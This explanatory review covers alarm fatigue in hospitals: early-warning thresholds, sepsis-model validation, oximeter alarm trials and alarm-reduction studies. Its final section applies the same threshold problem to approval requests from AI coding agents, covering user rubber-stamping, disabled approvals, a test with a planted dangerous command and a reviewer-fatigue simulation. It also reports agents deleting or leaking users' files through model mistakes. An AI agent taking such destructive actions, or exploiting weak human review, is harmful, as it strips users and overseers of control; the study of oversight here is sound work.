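The c-statistic takes into account even a NEWS2 cut-off of 1, which in Birmingham would have triggered alerts for 71.5 of every 100 patients on the first score of the day alone. In a hypothetical comparison by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, the score with the better c-statistic produces 16 alerts per 100 patients a day at its workable cut-off, and the other produces 6.

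### Starting from the number of alerts staff can answer

A hospital can instead decide how many alerts its staff can examine properly in a day, then choose the lowest cut-off that keeps alerts within that number. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend using the estimated alert rate in this way to guide discussions with the clinicians who will have to respond.

One full-time clinician per 100 beds can make about 4.8 one-hour visits a day, averaged over the year. In the Birmingham data, if the hospital allows one response per patient per day, a cut-off of 7 produces 4.1 alerts a day, which the clinician can handle, while a cut-off of 6 produces 7.1, which is too many. If staff must respond to every score that reaches the cut-off, the hospital has to raise it by two points, to 9. Based on the first score of the day, a cut-off of 7 catches 26% of events and a cut-off of 9 catches 13%.

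Hospitals can compare alert policies before putting them into use. Capan, Hoover and colleagues used records from three hospital units to estimate how many alerts staff would get under three sets of rules for triggering and muting them.

An alert budget is flawed because it takes the number of staff as given. A badly understaffed hospital would choose a very high cut-off, miss most events and still be within budget. The threshold rule can show whether the extra alerts from a lower cut-off would justify hiring someone to answer them. Baeyens and colleagues also allow for staffing, suggesting that wards with more nurses could use a cut-off of 4 on the geriatric score, at about 25 alerts per 100 patients a day.

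### Nurses as a filter

Most hospitals do not send a doctor to every patient whose early-warning score reaches 5. In Nottingham, ward nurses and a team of experienced coordinators review high scores first and decide which patients need a doctor. Gonem and colleagues studied this arrangement on evenings, nights and weekends for 765 admissions of respiratory patients, each with at least one request for a review because of possible deterioration.

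A quarter of the scores (8,971) were 5 or more, and 586 of those (6.5%) led to an urgent review by a doctor. Another 101 reviews were for patients with lower scores. Doctors changed the treatment in 57.6% of all the reviews.

The nurses did not necessarily ignore the other 93.5% of high scores. A patient can keep scoring 6 for two days after a doctor has made a plan, and every one of those scores counts as unanswered. It would be more serious if the nurses did not call a doctor for patients who needed one. Among patients who never had an urgent review, 7.3% died in hospital, but further treatment may not have helped some of them. Gonem and colleagues could not tell how many deaths a review might have prevented.

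Reviews changed treatment least often when the patient scored exactly 5 (38%). Gonem and colleagues suggest that nurses called about a 2 or a 3 because they were worried and about a 9 because the patient was plainly very ill, but often called about a 5, the national cut-off, because the protocol required it.

Nurses also used information that the score leaves out. NEWS2 gives 2 points for any extra oxygen, regardless of how much the patient needs or whether the need is growing. In Nottingham, for patients on the highest level of oxygen, 16.0% of scores were followed by a review if the need had just risen, compared with 4.7% if it had not. Software can also use such trends. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* describes a score based partly on changes over time, which reduced false alarms or missed cases compared with NEWS2.

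The filter left the doctors in Nottingham with 687 reviews, but the nurses and coordinators still had to judge nearly 9,000 high scores. Kaiser Permanente, an American hospital group, reduced both workloads. Its software uses laboratory results and patients' other illnesses as well as vital signs, and produced only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely so that ward staff would not tire of them. Pankhurst and colleagues report that fewer at-risk patients died within 30 days under this system. The hospitals introduced the software, the low alert rate and the remote nurses together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

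### Automated alerts in live use

Without a filter or an alert budget, automated alerts may achieve very little. An academic hospital and a community hospital added NEWS alerts to their electronic records in 2015. The system issued 175,357 alerts, or about 480 a day if they all came within the following year. Only 2.2% of the alerts at the academic hospital (about one in 45) and 7.4% at the community hospital (about one in 14) correctly predicted an event in the next 12 hours.

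Nurses generally ignored the alerts. After adjustment, the rate of death or transfer to intensive care was 6% lower than before at the academic hospital and 10% lower at the community hospital, but both differences could be due to chance. This is a fair test of simply switching on an alert, but it can't establish whether NEWS helps when people act on it, because here they mostly did not.

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, released its first sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found a c-statistic of 0.63, far below Epic's own figure. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The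 dispute was partly about what to count as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes, which are a poor guide to when sepsis began.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that earlier research on admitted patients found a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12% for the model's first version. With sepsis in 7% of stays, those figures would mean an alert in about one in five stays.

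Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
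| Threshold needed, on a scale of 0–100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| C-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV per hospital visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| NNE for sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. When Wong and colleagues ran the old version on the same patients, its positive predictive value (PPV) per visit was only 7 to 14%. But more than 100 organisations were still using it as of August 2025.

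A threshold of 14 in Michigan gave the same sensitivity as a threshold of 37 in Atlanta, so a single national threshold for this software would have given very different results in the two places. NEWS2 does have national cut-offs. The c-statistic was again a poor guide to workload per visit, since MetroHealth had the highest c-statistic but a lower PPV than Oregon.

Live use can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. The study counted a case of sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ failure. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a doubtful case, it helps that case meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. This is the reverse of the bias in Birmingham, where treatment could make a correct alert look false. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the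 rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests that the effect was small. But all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version, so the rate may have risen earlier.

Another test is whether the software can predict sepsis before clinicians suspect it. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the c-statistics fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75 under the research definition, when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. However, their average PPV across thresholds rose, so the early predictions were still useful.

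### One verdict per patient or one per prediction

The software recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and the results depend heavily on whether researchers evaluate it by patient or by prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did both with 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The second version of Epic's model ran silently there, so no alert could influence treatment.

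| | One verdict per hospital stay | One verdict per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Judging the software by patient makes it look better than it is. For a patient with sepsis, the researchers use the highest score in the eight hours before it began and ignore any earlier false alerts. For a patient without sepsis, they use the highest score of the whole stay, but the median stay was under five hours, which left little time for a false alert. Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the figure of 24 false alerts for each true one is closer to what they would experience. The hospitals had not adjusted the software to their own patients, which probably worsened both sets of results.

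Alerts would also have been more frequent at the start of a stay. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7 to 2.9% later. A hospital that used a daily average to set how many alerts it would accept could therefore overload its emergency department while leaving the wards with few alerts.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to protect staff from alarm fatigue. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but the PPV would stay low. In the Boston data, an eight-hour mute reduced the c-statistic from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues explain that patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert first, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have come at the right time. A hospital could limit this risk by letting a sharp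 rise in the score override the mute, or by having a nurse check the patient before alerts are muted.

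## Trials and before-and-after studies of reducing alarms

Stored records can show how many alarms a different threshold would have produced, but not how staff would have responded. To find that out, a hospital has to change its alarms and follow the patients. Many American hospitals have tried to reduce alarms since the Joint Commission made alarm management an accreditation goal, but a 1997 trial shows the trade-off most directly.

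### Lowering the oxygen limit

Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997), in *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, randomly assigned patients in a postoperative recovery room to one of two alarm limits on the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen saturation. The alarm sounded at 90% for one group and at 85% for the other.

| | Limit of 90% | Limit of 85% |
|---|---|---|
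| Patients | 320 | 327 |
| Alarms | 1,007 | 395 |
| Share of alarms that were false | 33% | 28% |
| Patients at 90% or less for over a minute | 11% | 20% |
| Patients at 85% or less for over a minute | 2% | 6% |

The lower limit reduced alarms by 61%, but three times as many patients spent over a minute at 85% or less. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trial was small enough that the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.3.

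The most likely reason is that nurses acted on the early alarms. When a drowsy patient's saturation fell to 89%, an alarm sounded in the first group, and a nurse could rouse the patient or give oxygen before it fell further. In the second group, no alarm sounded until saturation reached 85%. Some patients may have recovered because of the early alarms, though someone reviewing the recordings later might have dismissed many of these alarms as unimportant because the patient soon recovered.

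Most of the alarms that disappeared were true. Based on the percentages, false alarms fell from about 332 to 111 and true ones from about 675 to 284. For every 100 patients, the lower limit prevented about 194 alarms but let about four more patients spend over a minute at 85% or less, or roughly 50 fewer alarms for each additional patient. The trial measured oxygen levels rather than injuries or deaths, so it doesn't show whether the harm from such a minute outweighs the benefit of fewer alarms.

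Alarms are also easy to answer in a recovery room. Patients with the higher limit set off about three alarms each, and two-thirds were true. People in the laboratory experiments responded quickly to alarms that reliable. On a ward where each patient sets off a hundred alarms a day, nurses might not answer the extra alarms from a higher limit, so those alarms might not protect patients.

Even so, the trial is a good reason not to choose a limit from alarm counts alone. Masabo and colleagues used only alarm counts when they proposed a limit of 80% for premature babies in Nairobi.

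### Delays and averaging

A monitor with an alarm delay sounds only if the reading stays beyond the limit for a set number of seconds. Using the recordings from the 90% group, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed 60% of the alarms, about as many as the lower limit of 85% did. The delay should be safer for a patient whose saturation settles at 88%, because the alarm would still sound, though 15 seconds late, while with a limit of 85% it would not sound at all.

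But they did not try the delay on patients, and the calculation assumes that each dip would have lasted just as long without an immediate alarm. Some dips probably ended within 15 seconds because the alarm woke the patient or brought a nurse. Those dips would have lasted longer with a delay, so it would have removed somewhat fewer alarms than calculated, and some patients' oxygen would have fallen further. Paine and colleagues also mention the risk that staff would learn later about a sudden, severe fall in oxygen.

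A year later, the same two researchers compared more settings, using recordings from 200 patients after surgery (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1998, *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms*). A limit of 90% would have set off 1,535 alarms, 705 of them false. Either delaying alarms by six seconds or averaging the readings over ten seconds, which smooths out brief disturbances, would have removed almost half of the alarms. Lowering the limit to 85% would have removed 82%, about as many as an 18-second delay or a 42-second average.

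The lower limit, though, removed fewer false alarms than the other methods did, because a slipping sensor can produce any reading, however low, while most real dips go only slightly below 90%. Only 73 of the 830 real episodes reached 85%. If each of those set off one alarm, about 200 of the 276 alarms left at the lower limit were false, and the share of true alarms fell from 54% to 26%. A hospital that lowered its limit to win back nurses' trust could therefore end up with fewer but less reliable alarms. This did not happen in the 1997 trial, where the share of false alarms fell slightly, so the effect must depend on the patients and the equipment.

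Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman preferred averaging readings over about 40 seconds to lowering the alarm limit, but a long average can completely hide a short, deep dip.

Nurses often wait to see whether an alarm continues before they respond, as they did in the Dutch newborn unit. A built-in delay would spare them the alarms that stop during that wait. But if nurses keep waiting out of habit after the hospital adds the delay, a baby whose oxygen really is low will wait longer for help.

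A hospital can also leave the bedside alarm unchanged and delay only the message to the nurse, as Cvach and colleagues tried with pagers in 2014. Paine and colleagues report that the trend in that study suggested a drop of 0.75 alarms per bed per day, but it included no statistical test or measure of safety.

### Wider limits and fewer alarm grades

Monitors sort alarms into grades, such as crisis, warning and advisory. A hospital can widen the alarm limits so that fewer readings count as abnormal, and regrade alarms so that less important ones appear on the screen silently. In 2014 Whalen and colleagues did both on a cardiac unit. According to Paine and colleagues, audible alarms fell by 89% and adverse events did not increase. Graham and colleagues had made similar changes in 2010 and reported 43% fewer alarms, but they did not report on safety or test whether chance could explain the drop.

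Small changes to a limit can have large effects, because many readings lie just beyond it. Johns Hopkins Hospital lowered the oxygen limit in one unit from 90% to 88% and had 63% fewer oximeter alarms, according to *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance*. In the 1997 trial, the same reduction required a five-point change.

Dartmouth, an academic hospital in New Hampshire, chose an oxygen saturation limit of 80% with a 15-second delay. *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence* (2024) explains why the limit is so low. A small change in oxygen is useful to know about in an operating theatre, where staff constantly adjust the anaesthetic, but on an ordinary ward the monitor is meant to detect when a patient is close to respiratory arrest. In one study of patients after surgery, 37% had a reading of 90% or less, and many of them were in no immediate danger.

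Taenzer and colleagues reported in 2010 that after the ward began monitoring every patient this way, emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. The ward had only four alarms per patient per day. Of the eight intervention studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed, this is the only one that found an improvement in serious outcomes. It also compared the ward with others over the same period, which makes a hospital-wide trend a less likely explanation.

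However, Dartmouth was adding monitors for patients who previously had no continuous monitoring. The results suggest that a monitor with an insensitive alarm is better than occasional checks by staff. They don't show whether 80% is a better limit than 90% for patients who already have a monitor, and the 1997 trial suggests that 80% would be worse in a recovery room. A busy ward has fewer nurses per patient, so a needless alarm takes more care away from other patients. By the threshold rule, the right oxygen limit could therefore be lower on the ward than in the recovery room.

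### Electrodes and leads

Some measures reduce alarms by improving the signal rather than changing the thresholds. Chest electrodes make poorer contact as their gel dries out, and a poor signal can look like an abnormal rhythm or set off a technical alarm. Cvach and colleagues had staff replace the electrodes daily on two units in 2013 and counted 46% fewer alarms per bed, but did not run a statistical test.

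That effect is surprisingly large, given that the signal was poor in only about 9% of the false rhythm alarms at UCSF. But the 46% covers alarms of all kinds, not just the six types of rhythm alarm in the UCSF figure.

The wires that connect the electrodes to the monitor can also fail. Albert and colleagues (2015) compared disposable wires with reusable ones in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of patients, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. Disposable wires led to 29% fewer alarms for a lost signal or a detached lead, but made no clear difference to alarms caused by signal interference. Paine and colleagues report no harm to patients.

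This result is modest, but better wires are safer than switching off technical alarms. With better wires, the "leads-off" alarm that staff silenced before the 2006 death at MetroWest would sound less often, but it would still sound when a lead came off.

### Limits fitted to the patient

Adjusting alarm limits for the few patients who produce most of the alarms should be very effective, but a nurse has to notice which alarms keep recurring and find time to change the limits.

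In a 56-bed intensive care unit, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested software that prompts nurses to change alarm limits. If someone had silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or the reading had been beyond its limit for more than a fifth of that time, a message appeared the next time a nurse pressed "silence" at the bedside. The nurse could change the limit there or close the message.

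Alarms of the types the software covered fell by only 4.7%. Blood pressure alarms fell by 15.9%, breathing alarms by 11.8% and heart rate alarms by 9.3%, but oxygen alarms hardly changed. The total number of medium- and high-priority alarms fell from about 155 per bed per day to 151.

Several factors may explain the small effect. The unit had already lowered its oxygen limit to 88% and lengthened the delay to 15 seconds, so the easiest reductions in alarms may have been made by then. Patients in the second period were also slightly less conscious on average, and sicker patients may set off more alarms. The message is also another alert, which a nurse tired of alerts can close without reading. Ruppel and colleagues worried about this, but they do not report how often nurses changed a limit after seeing the message.

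### Stopping needless monitoring

Hospitals can also prevent needless alarms by taking monitors off patients who don't need them. The best recent trials of this concern infants with bronchiolitis, a common viral infection of the small airways. American guidelines advise against continuous oxygen monitoring for these children once they are breathing ordinary air.

Mahant, Wahi and colleagues tested whether less monitoring is safe in a randomised trial in Ontario, *Intermittent vs Continuous Pulse Oximetry in Hospitalized Infants With Stabilized Bronchiolitis* (2021). Nurses checked the oxygen levels of 114 infants every four hours, and 115 others stayed on a continuous monitor. The two groups had similar lengths of stay and safety results, and nurses were more satisfied with the intermittent checks. Children's Mercy's *Pediatric bronchiolitis intermittent pulse oximetry OK* describes an earlier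 randomised trial of the same question at four American hospitals.

Bonafide (2024), in the *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, gives interim results from Eliminating Monitor Overuse, a large trial that tried to persuade staff to stop monitoring children needlessly. At the start, infants who were not receiving oxygen were on a continuous monitor, against the guidelines, in 54% of observations. Staff in 36 hospitals then attended teaching sessions and saw figures on their own unit's monitoring. Observers who found a child on a needless monitor also asked the clinician about it on the spot. The share of observations with needless monitoring fell to 30%.

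Half of the hospitals, chosen at random, also received help to build guidance on monitoring into their electronic records. This made no significant difference during the teaching. Bonafide had expected that, because the guidance was meant to maintain the improvement after the teaching and feedback stopped.

The improvement seems to have lasted into the next winter. Kern-Goldberger, Faerber and colleagues (2026), in *Association between clinician team structure and continuous pulse oximetry overuse among infants*, combined observations from the teaching period with a similar number from the following winter, after the teaching had ended. Monitoring was needless in 29% of the combined observations. If the figure was 30% during the teaching, it was about 28% afterwards. These figures combine hospitals with and without the electronic guidance, so they can't show whether the guidance was responsible.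 Hospital staff also made the observations when it was convenient, so they may have missed times when monitoring was more common.

Kern-Goldberger and colleagues cite earlier research in which infants monitored unnecessarily had 6.7 alarms an hour, compared with 0.5 for those monitored according to the guidelines. If monitoring explains the whole difference, a drop of 24 percentage points in unnecessary monitoring would prevent an average of about 36 alarms a day for each infant with bronchiolitis who is breathing ordinary air.

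Removing a monitor avoids the difficulty with a lower oxygen limit if the patient gains nothing from continuous monitoring. Other children on the ward might benefit most, if nurses reach them sooner. The Ontario trial compared only the infants with bronchiolitis, so it could not have detected that benefit.

For adults, the easiest approach may be to end monitoring by default. Paine and colleagues describe a hospital that redesigned its order form for heart monitoring so that doctors had to give a reason, each with a recommended duration. Use of the monitors fell immediately and stayed lower.

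### Software that suppresses false rhythm alarms

Some software checks a heart rhythm alarm against other signals before sounding it. If the heart trace appears to show a cardiac arrest but the pressure in an artery is still rising and falling normally, the alarm is almost certainly false. Researchers usually develop these programs on stored recordings. On such recordings, Syed and Yasaei suppressed 74.8% of false ventricular tachycardia alarms and 1.5% of real ones.

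If that software had performed equally well during the month Drew and colleagues studied at UCSF, it would have removed about 2,500 of the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia and silenced seven or eight of the 502 real ones. Only 12 of the real episodes lasted long enough to need treatment. If the software was as likely to silence the alarms for those episodes as any other real alarm, it would have silenced one about every five or six months across the five units.

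That error rate would be worrying if nobody else noticed the arrest, but another alarm would often sound, and software may recognise a long episode more easily than a short one. Nurses might also reach the other arrests faster with 2,500 fewer false alarms a month. A test on recordings cannot measure that benefit, so it can show the harm of suppressing alarms but not whether the benefit outweighs it.

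Checking for missed events also requires a second measurement independent of the alarm. Bohnhorst, Peter and Poets (2000), in *Pulse oximeters reliability in detecting hypoxemia and bradycardia*, examined whether newer oximeters with fewer false alarms missed more real events. They also measured premature babies' oxygen pressure through the skin, so they could identify a fall that an oximeter missed. With only 17 babies, they could detect frequent misses but not rare ones.

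### Which part of a bundle worked

Most hospitals introduce several measures together. Dandoy and colleagues (2014) reduced alarms on a children's ward by 78%, from 180 to 40 per patient per day. Staff changed electrodes daily, adjusted alarm limits and delays, and took children off monitors they no longer needed. The ward reported no missed emergencies.

Another hospital could not tell from Dandoy and colleagues' result which of the measures to copy. If daily electrode changes removed 46% of alarms, as in Cvach and colleagues' study, and a 15-second delay removed 60% of the rest, 22% would remain. That is almost exactly what Dandoy and colleagues found, and the other measures would have contributed nothing. The true effects on that ward could have been different. Electrode changes and delays also overlap, because both remove brief alarms caused by a poor signal, so their combined effect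 is probably smaller than this calculation implies.

Introducing the changes one at a time gives a better idea. McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, did this for babies receiving extra oxygen at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. They counted low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped without anyone silencing them:

| Stage | Oxygen limits | Delay for low and high readings | Sensor | Alarms per baby per hour |
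|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90–95% | 10 and 10 seconds | Old | 14 |
| 1 | 88–97% | 10 and 10 seconds | Old | 10 |
| 2 | 88–97% | 10 and 10 seconds | New | 8 |
| 3 | 88–97% | 20 and 10 seconds | Old | 6 |
| 4 | 88–97% | 20 and 10 seconds | New | 8 |
| 5 | 86–97% | 20 and 20 seconds | New | 5 |
| Follow-up | 86–97% | 20 and 20 seconds | Old | 6 |

Widening the limits reduced the alarms from 14 to 10, and a longer delay for low readings reduced them from 10 to 6 with the same sensor. McCauley and colleagues also attribute part of the reduction to the new sensor, but the table provides little support for this. The new sensor had fewer alarms than the old one with the short delay (8 instead of 10) but more with the longer delay (8 instead of 6). When the unit returned to the old sensor at the end, the rate rose only from 5 to 6.

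Each stage covered just 30 days of monitoring, spread over a small number of babies, so differences of one or two alarms an hour may reflect which babies were on the unit. Hospitals also tend to start these projects when alarms are unusually frequent, and the number might then fall a little even if the hospital did nothing. In a before-and-after comparison, that fall would look like an effect of the project. A stronger design would assign wards at random to different combinations of measures.

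### Whether nurses respond better

Reducing alarms is meant to speed up responses to the ones that matter, but few researchers have measured whether it does. None of the eight intervention studies in Paine and colleagues' review reported nurses' response times as an outcome. Five measured safety in some form, and the rest mainly counted alarms.

After the 64% reduction at the Mayo Clinic, 91% of surveyed staff agreed that frequent alarms reduce trust and lead caregivers to turn alarms off or ignore them, compared with 84% before. About a third (34%) had seen a delayed response to an urgent situation because of alarm fatigue, compared with 37% before. Neither change was statistically significant. Fewer staff said that parents worried about slow responses (32%, down from 51%).

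In the intensive care unit that Ruppel and colleagues studied, alarms fell by only about 3%, or four per bed per day. Yet nurses reported spending less time on needless alarms, and fewer said they had encountered someone ignoring an important one. Such a small drop in alarms could hardly have caused these changes. The nurses knew that the unit had just installed software to help with alarms, and the two surveys may have reached different nurses. Philips, which makes the software, trained the nurses and employed some of the study's authors.

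So staff noticed little difference after a large reduction and a clear improvement after a tiny one. Surveys like these can't replace measured response times. Bonafide's group had already shown how to time responses with cameras, and a hospital could do the same before and after it changes its alarms. Nurses may be slow to notice that alarms have become more reliable, so measuring responses after only a few weeks could miss a real benefit.

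### Why "no adverse events" proves little

Many of these projects report that no patient came to harm, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds because such harm is rare. Suppose missed emergencies kill one in every 1,000 patients on a unit, and a new alarm setting doubles this to two. A hospital that follows 500 patients after the change should expect one such death, but has a 37% chance of seeing none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, it would need about 23,500 patients before the change and the same number after it.

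Ruppel and colleagues found no alarm-related adverse events among 659 patients after the software was installed. When a study finds no events, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of patients, with 95% confidence. Here that is one event for every 220 patients, which would be a serious problem in a busy unit. Events are also counted only if someone recognises that they were related to an alarm, and incident reports from Massachusetts and Pennsylvania show that this is often unclear.

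One solution is to measure something more common that would get worse before patients died. McCauley and colleagues tracked how much time babies spent in the target range of 90 to 95% oxygen saturation, which was 50% before and after the changes. They concluded that the changes had done no harm. But this measure counts all readings outside the range alike, so a baby could spend less time at 97% and more at 82% without changing the total. Time spent below 85% would have been more informative, because the new limits and delays allowed low readings to continue for longer.

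Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman counted minutes of low oxygen, so 647 patients were enough to detect a threefold increase with the lower alarm limit. If they had counted only deaths, they would probably have found none in either group, and could have reported that the lower limit removed 61% of alarms with no adverse events.

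## AI agents that ask too often: evidence on approval requests

Many AI agents pause before acting to ask permission from their principal, the person or organisation that gave them the task. These approval requests raise a threshold problem similar to that of clinical alarms. Most of the proposed actions are harmless, so the person answering may get used to rubber-stamping the requests, or approving them without examining them.

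### How approval requests work

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on the user's computer. The user describes a task, and a language model chooses one action at a time, such as changing a file or running a command. A surrounding program carries out each action and returns the result to the model. Before some actions, the program pauses and shows the user the proposed action. The user can allow it, refuse it or, in many products, tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind.

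Developers decide which actions trigger an approval request, and their choice works like the alarm limit on a bedside monitor. The AI company Anthropic at first chose a very sensitive threshold for its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that by default the agent asked for approval of every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), so users could not start a large task and walk away.

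An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in a single task. A user who has approved 200 requests without trouble has learned that reading them rarely changes the answer. Approving takes one click, while working out what a long command does may take half a minute, and refusing holds up the work. Users can drift into approving requests without reading them, and nothing corrects the habit until a harmful request arrives. They do this for much the same two reasons that nurses stop answering alarms: they expect each request to be harmless, or they have too many to read.

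### What approval rates show

Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

An approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully, just as an override rate alone can't show whether clinicians review drug warnings carefully. Suppose that one of 1,000 requests is dangerous. A careful user might refuse that one and 29 others they don't want, while a careless user might refuse 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careless user has only a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous action.

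Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so users do refuse an agent when they have an opinion about what it proposes. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject one just to ask for changes. The contrast between how users respond to plans and to commands is therefore consistent with rubber-stamping of commands, but doesn't prove it.

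Many people turn approval requests off, which is a better sign that the requests are a burden. A quarter of Claude Code sessions in which a user was present started with all requests disabled. About 62% of users had at some point worked that way or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Some of these users may have been working in an isolated copy of their files, where the agent could do little damage, so turning off the requests was not necessarily careless.

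Users also grant agents more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

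The reasons for the interruptions only weakly support this. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file. Users who had a bad experience early may never reach 750 sessions, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody changed their habits.

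### Reports of damage and interviews with users

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with all approval requests turned off.) In 105 of the reports, a weakness in user review contributed to the problem. The user had approved everything in advance in 80 of these, and the request gave too little information to judge in 31, with some reports involving both.

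In most of these failures of review, the agent had stopped asking for approval, so nobody rubber-stamped a particular request. Zhong and colleagues say people turn the requests off because a session has hundreds of them. That is plausible, but some people want speed from the start, and a report that an agent wiped a drive can't establish why its owner had turned off the requests weeks earlier.

Problems with user review were also the least common of the three kinds of cause. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and flaws in the surrounding program to 218. Like hospital incident reports, these reports leave out the times when the safeguard worked, so nobody can use them to calculate how often review fails.

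Interviews come closer to the reasons. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about requests:

| How respondents handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Believe they read requests carefully | 47.7% |
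| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that "I stopped caring". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Sending fewer requests would not remove this time pressure, which is a separate problem from repetition.

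The top row of the table looks more like triage than fatigue. These practitioners say they save their attention for the requests that could do the most harm, just as the nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. Whether they succeed is unclear, because people may not notice what they approved without reading.

### Testing users with a dangerous request

To test how people respond to approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the approval requests.

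Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused about 5%. This is the most direct evidence that people scrutinize requests less carefully as they accumulate.

Even early on, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, a much larger failure than the later fall from 17% to 5%. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from their daily work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment that held none of their own files. Fewer requests per session would not obviously fix any of these problems.

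The fall may also have more than one cause. A tester who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth request sooner than one who reads everything, so the late group may have contained more people who were careless all along. A stronger test would randomly assign people to see many or few requests before the dangerous one. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so it is unclear how well they could tell harmless commands from dangerous ones.

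### A simulated reviewer who tires

If attention does run out, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. A program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a fixed capacity, and then gets steadily worse:

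Share of dangerous actions caught = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions in the dataset makes no mistakes on the first 25, gets worse over the next 40, and catches only one in five dangerous actions among the last 60. Needless early requests use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones later.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when the agent asks about everything |
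|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The risk scores came from fixed rules and a real language model, but the reviewer and the fatigue are invented. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The same paper includes a separate calculation without fatigue, in which the penalty for letting the worst actions through is 50 times the penalty for a needless request. The policy with the lowest overall penalty was to ask about almost everything.

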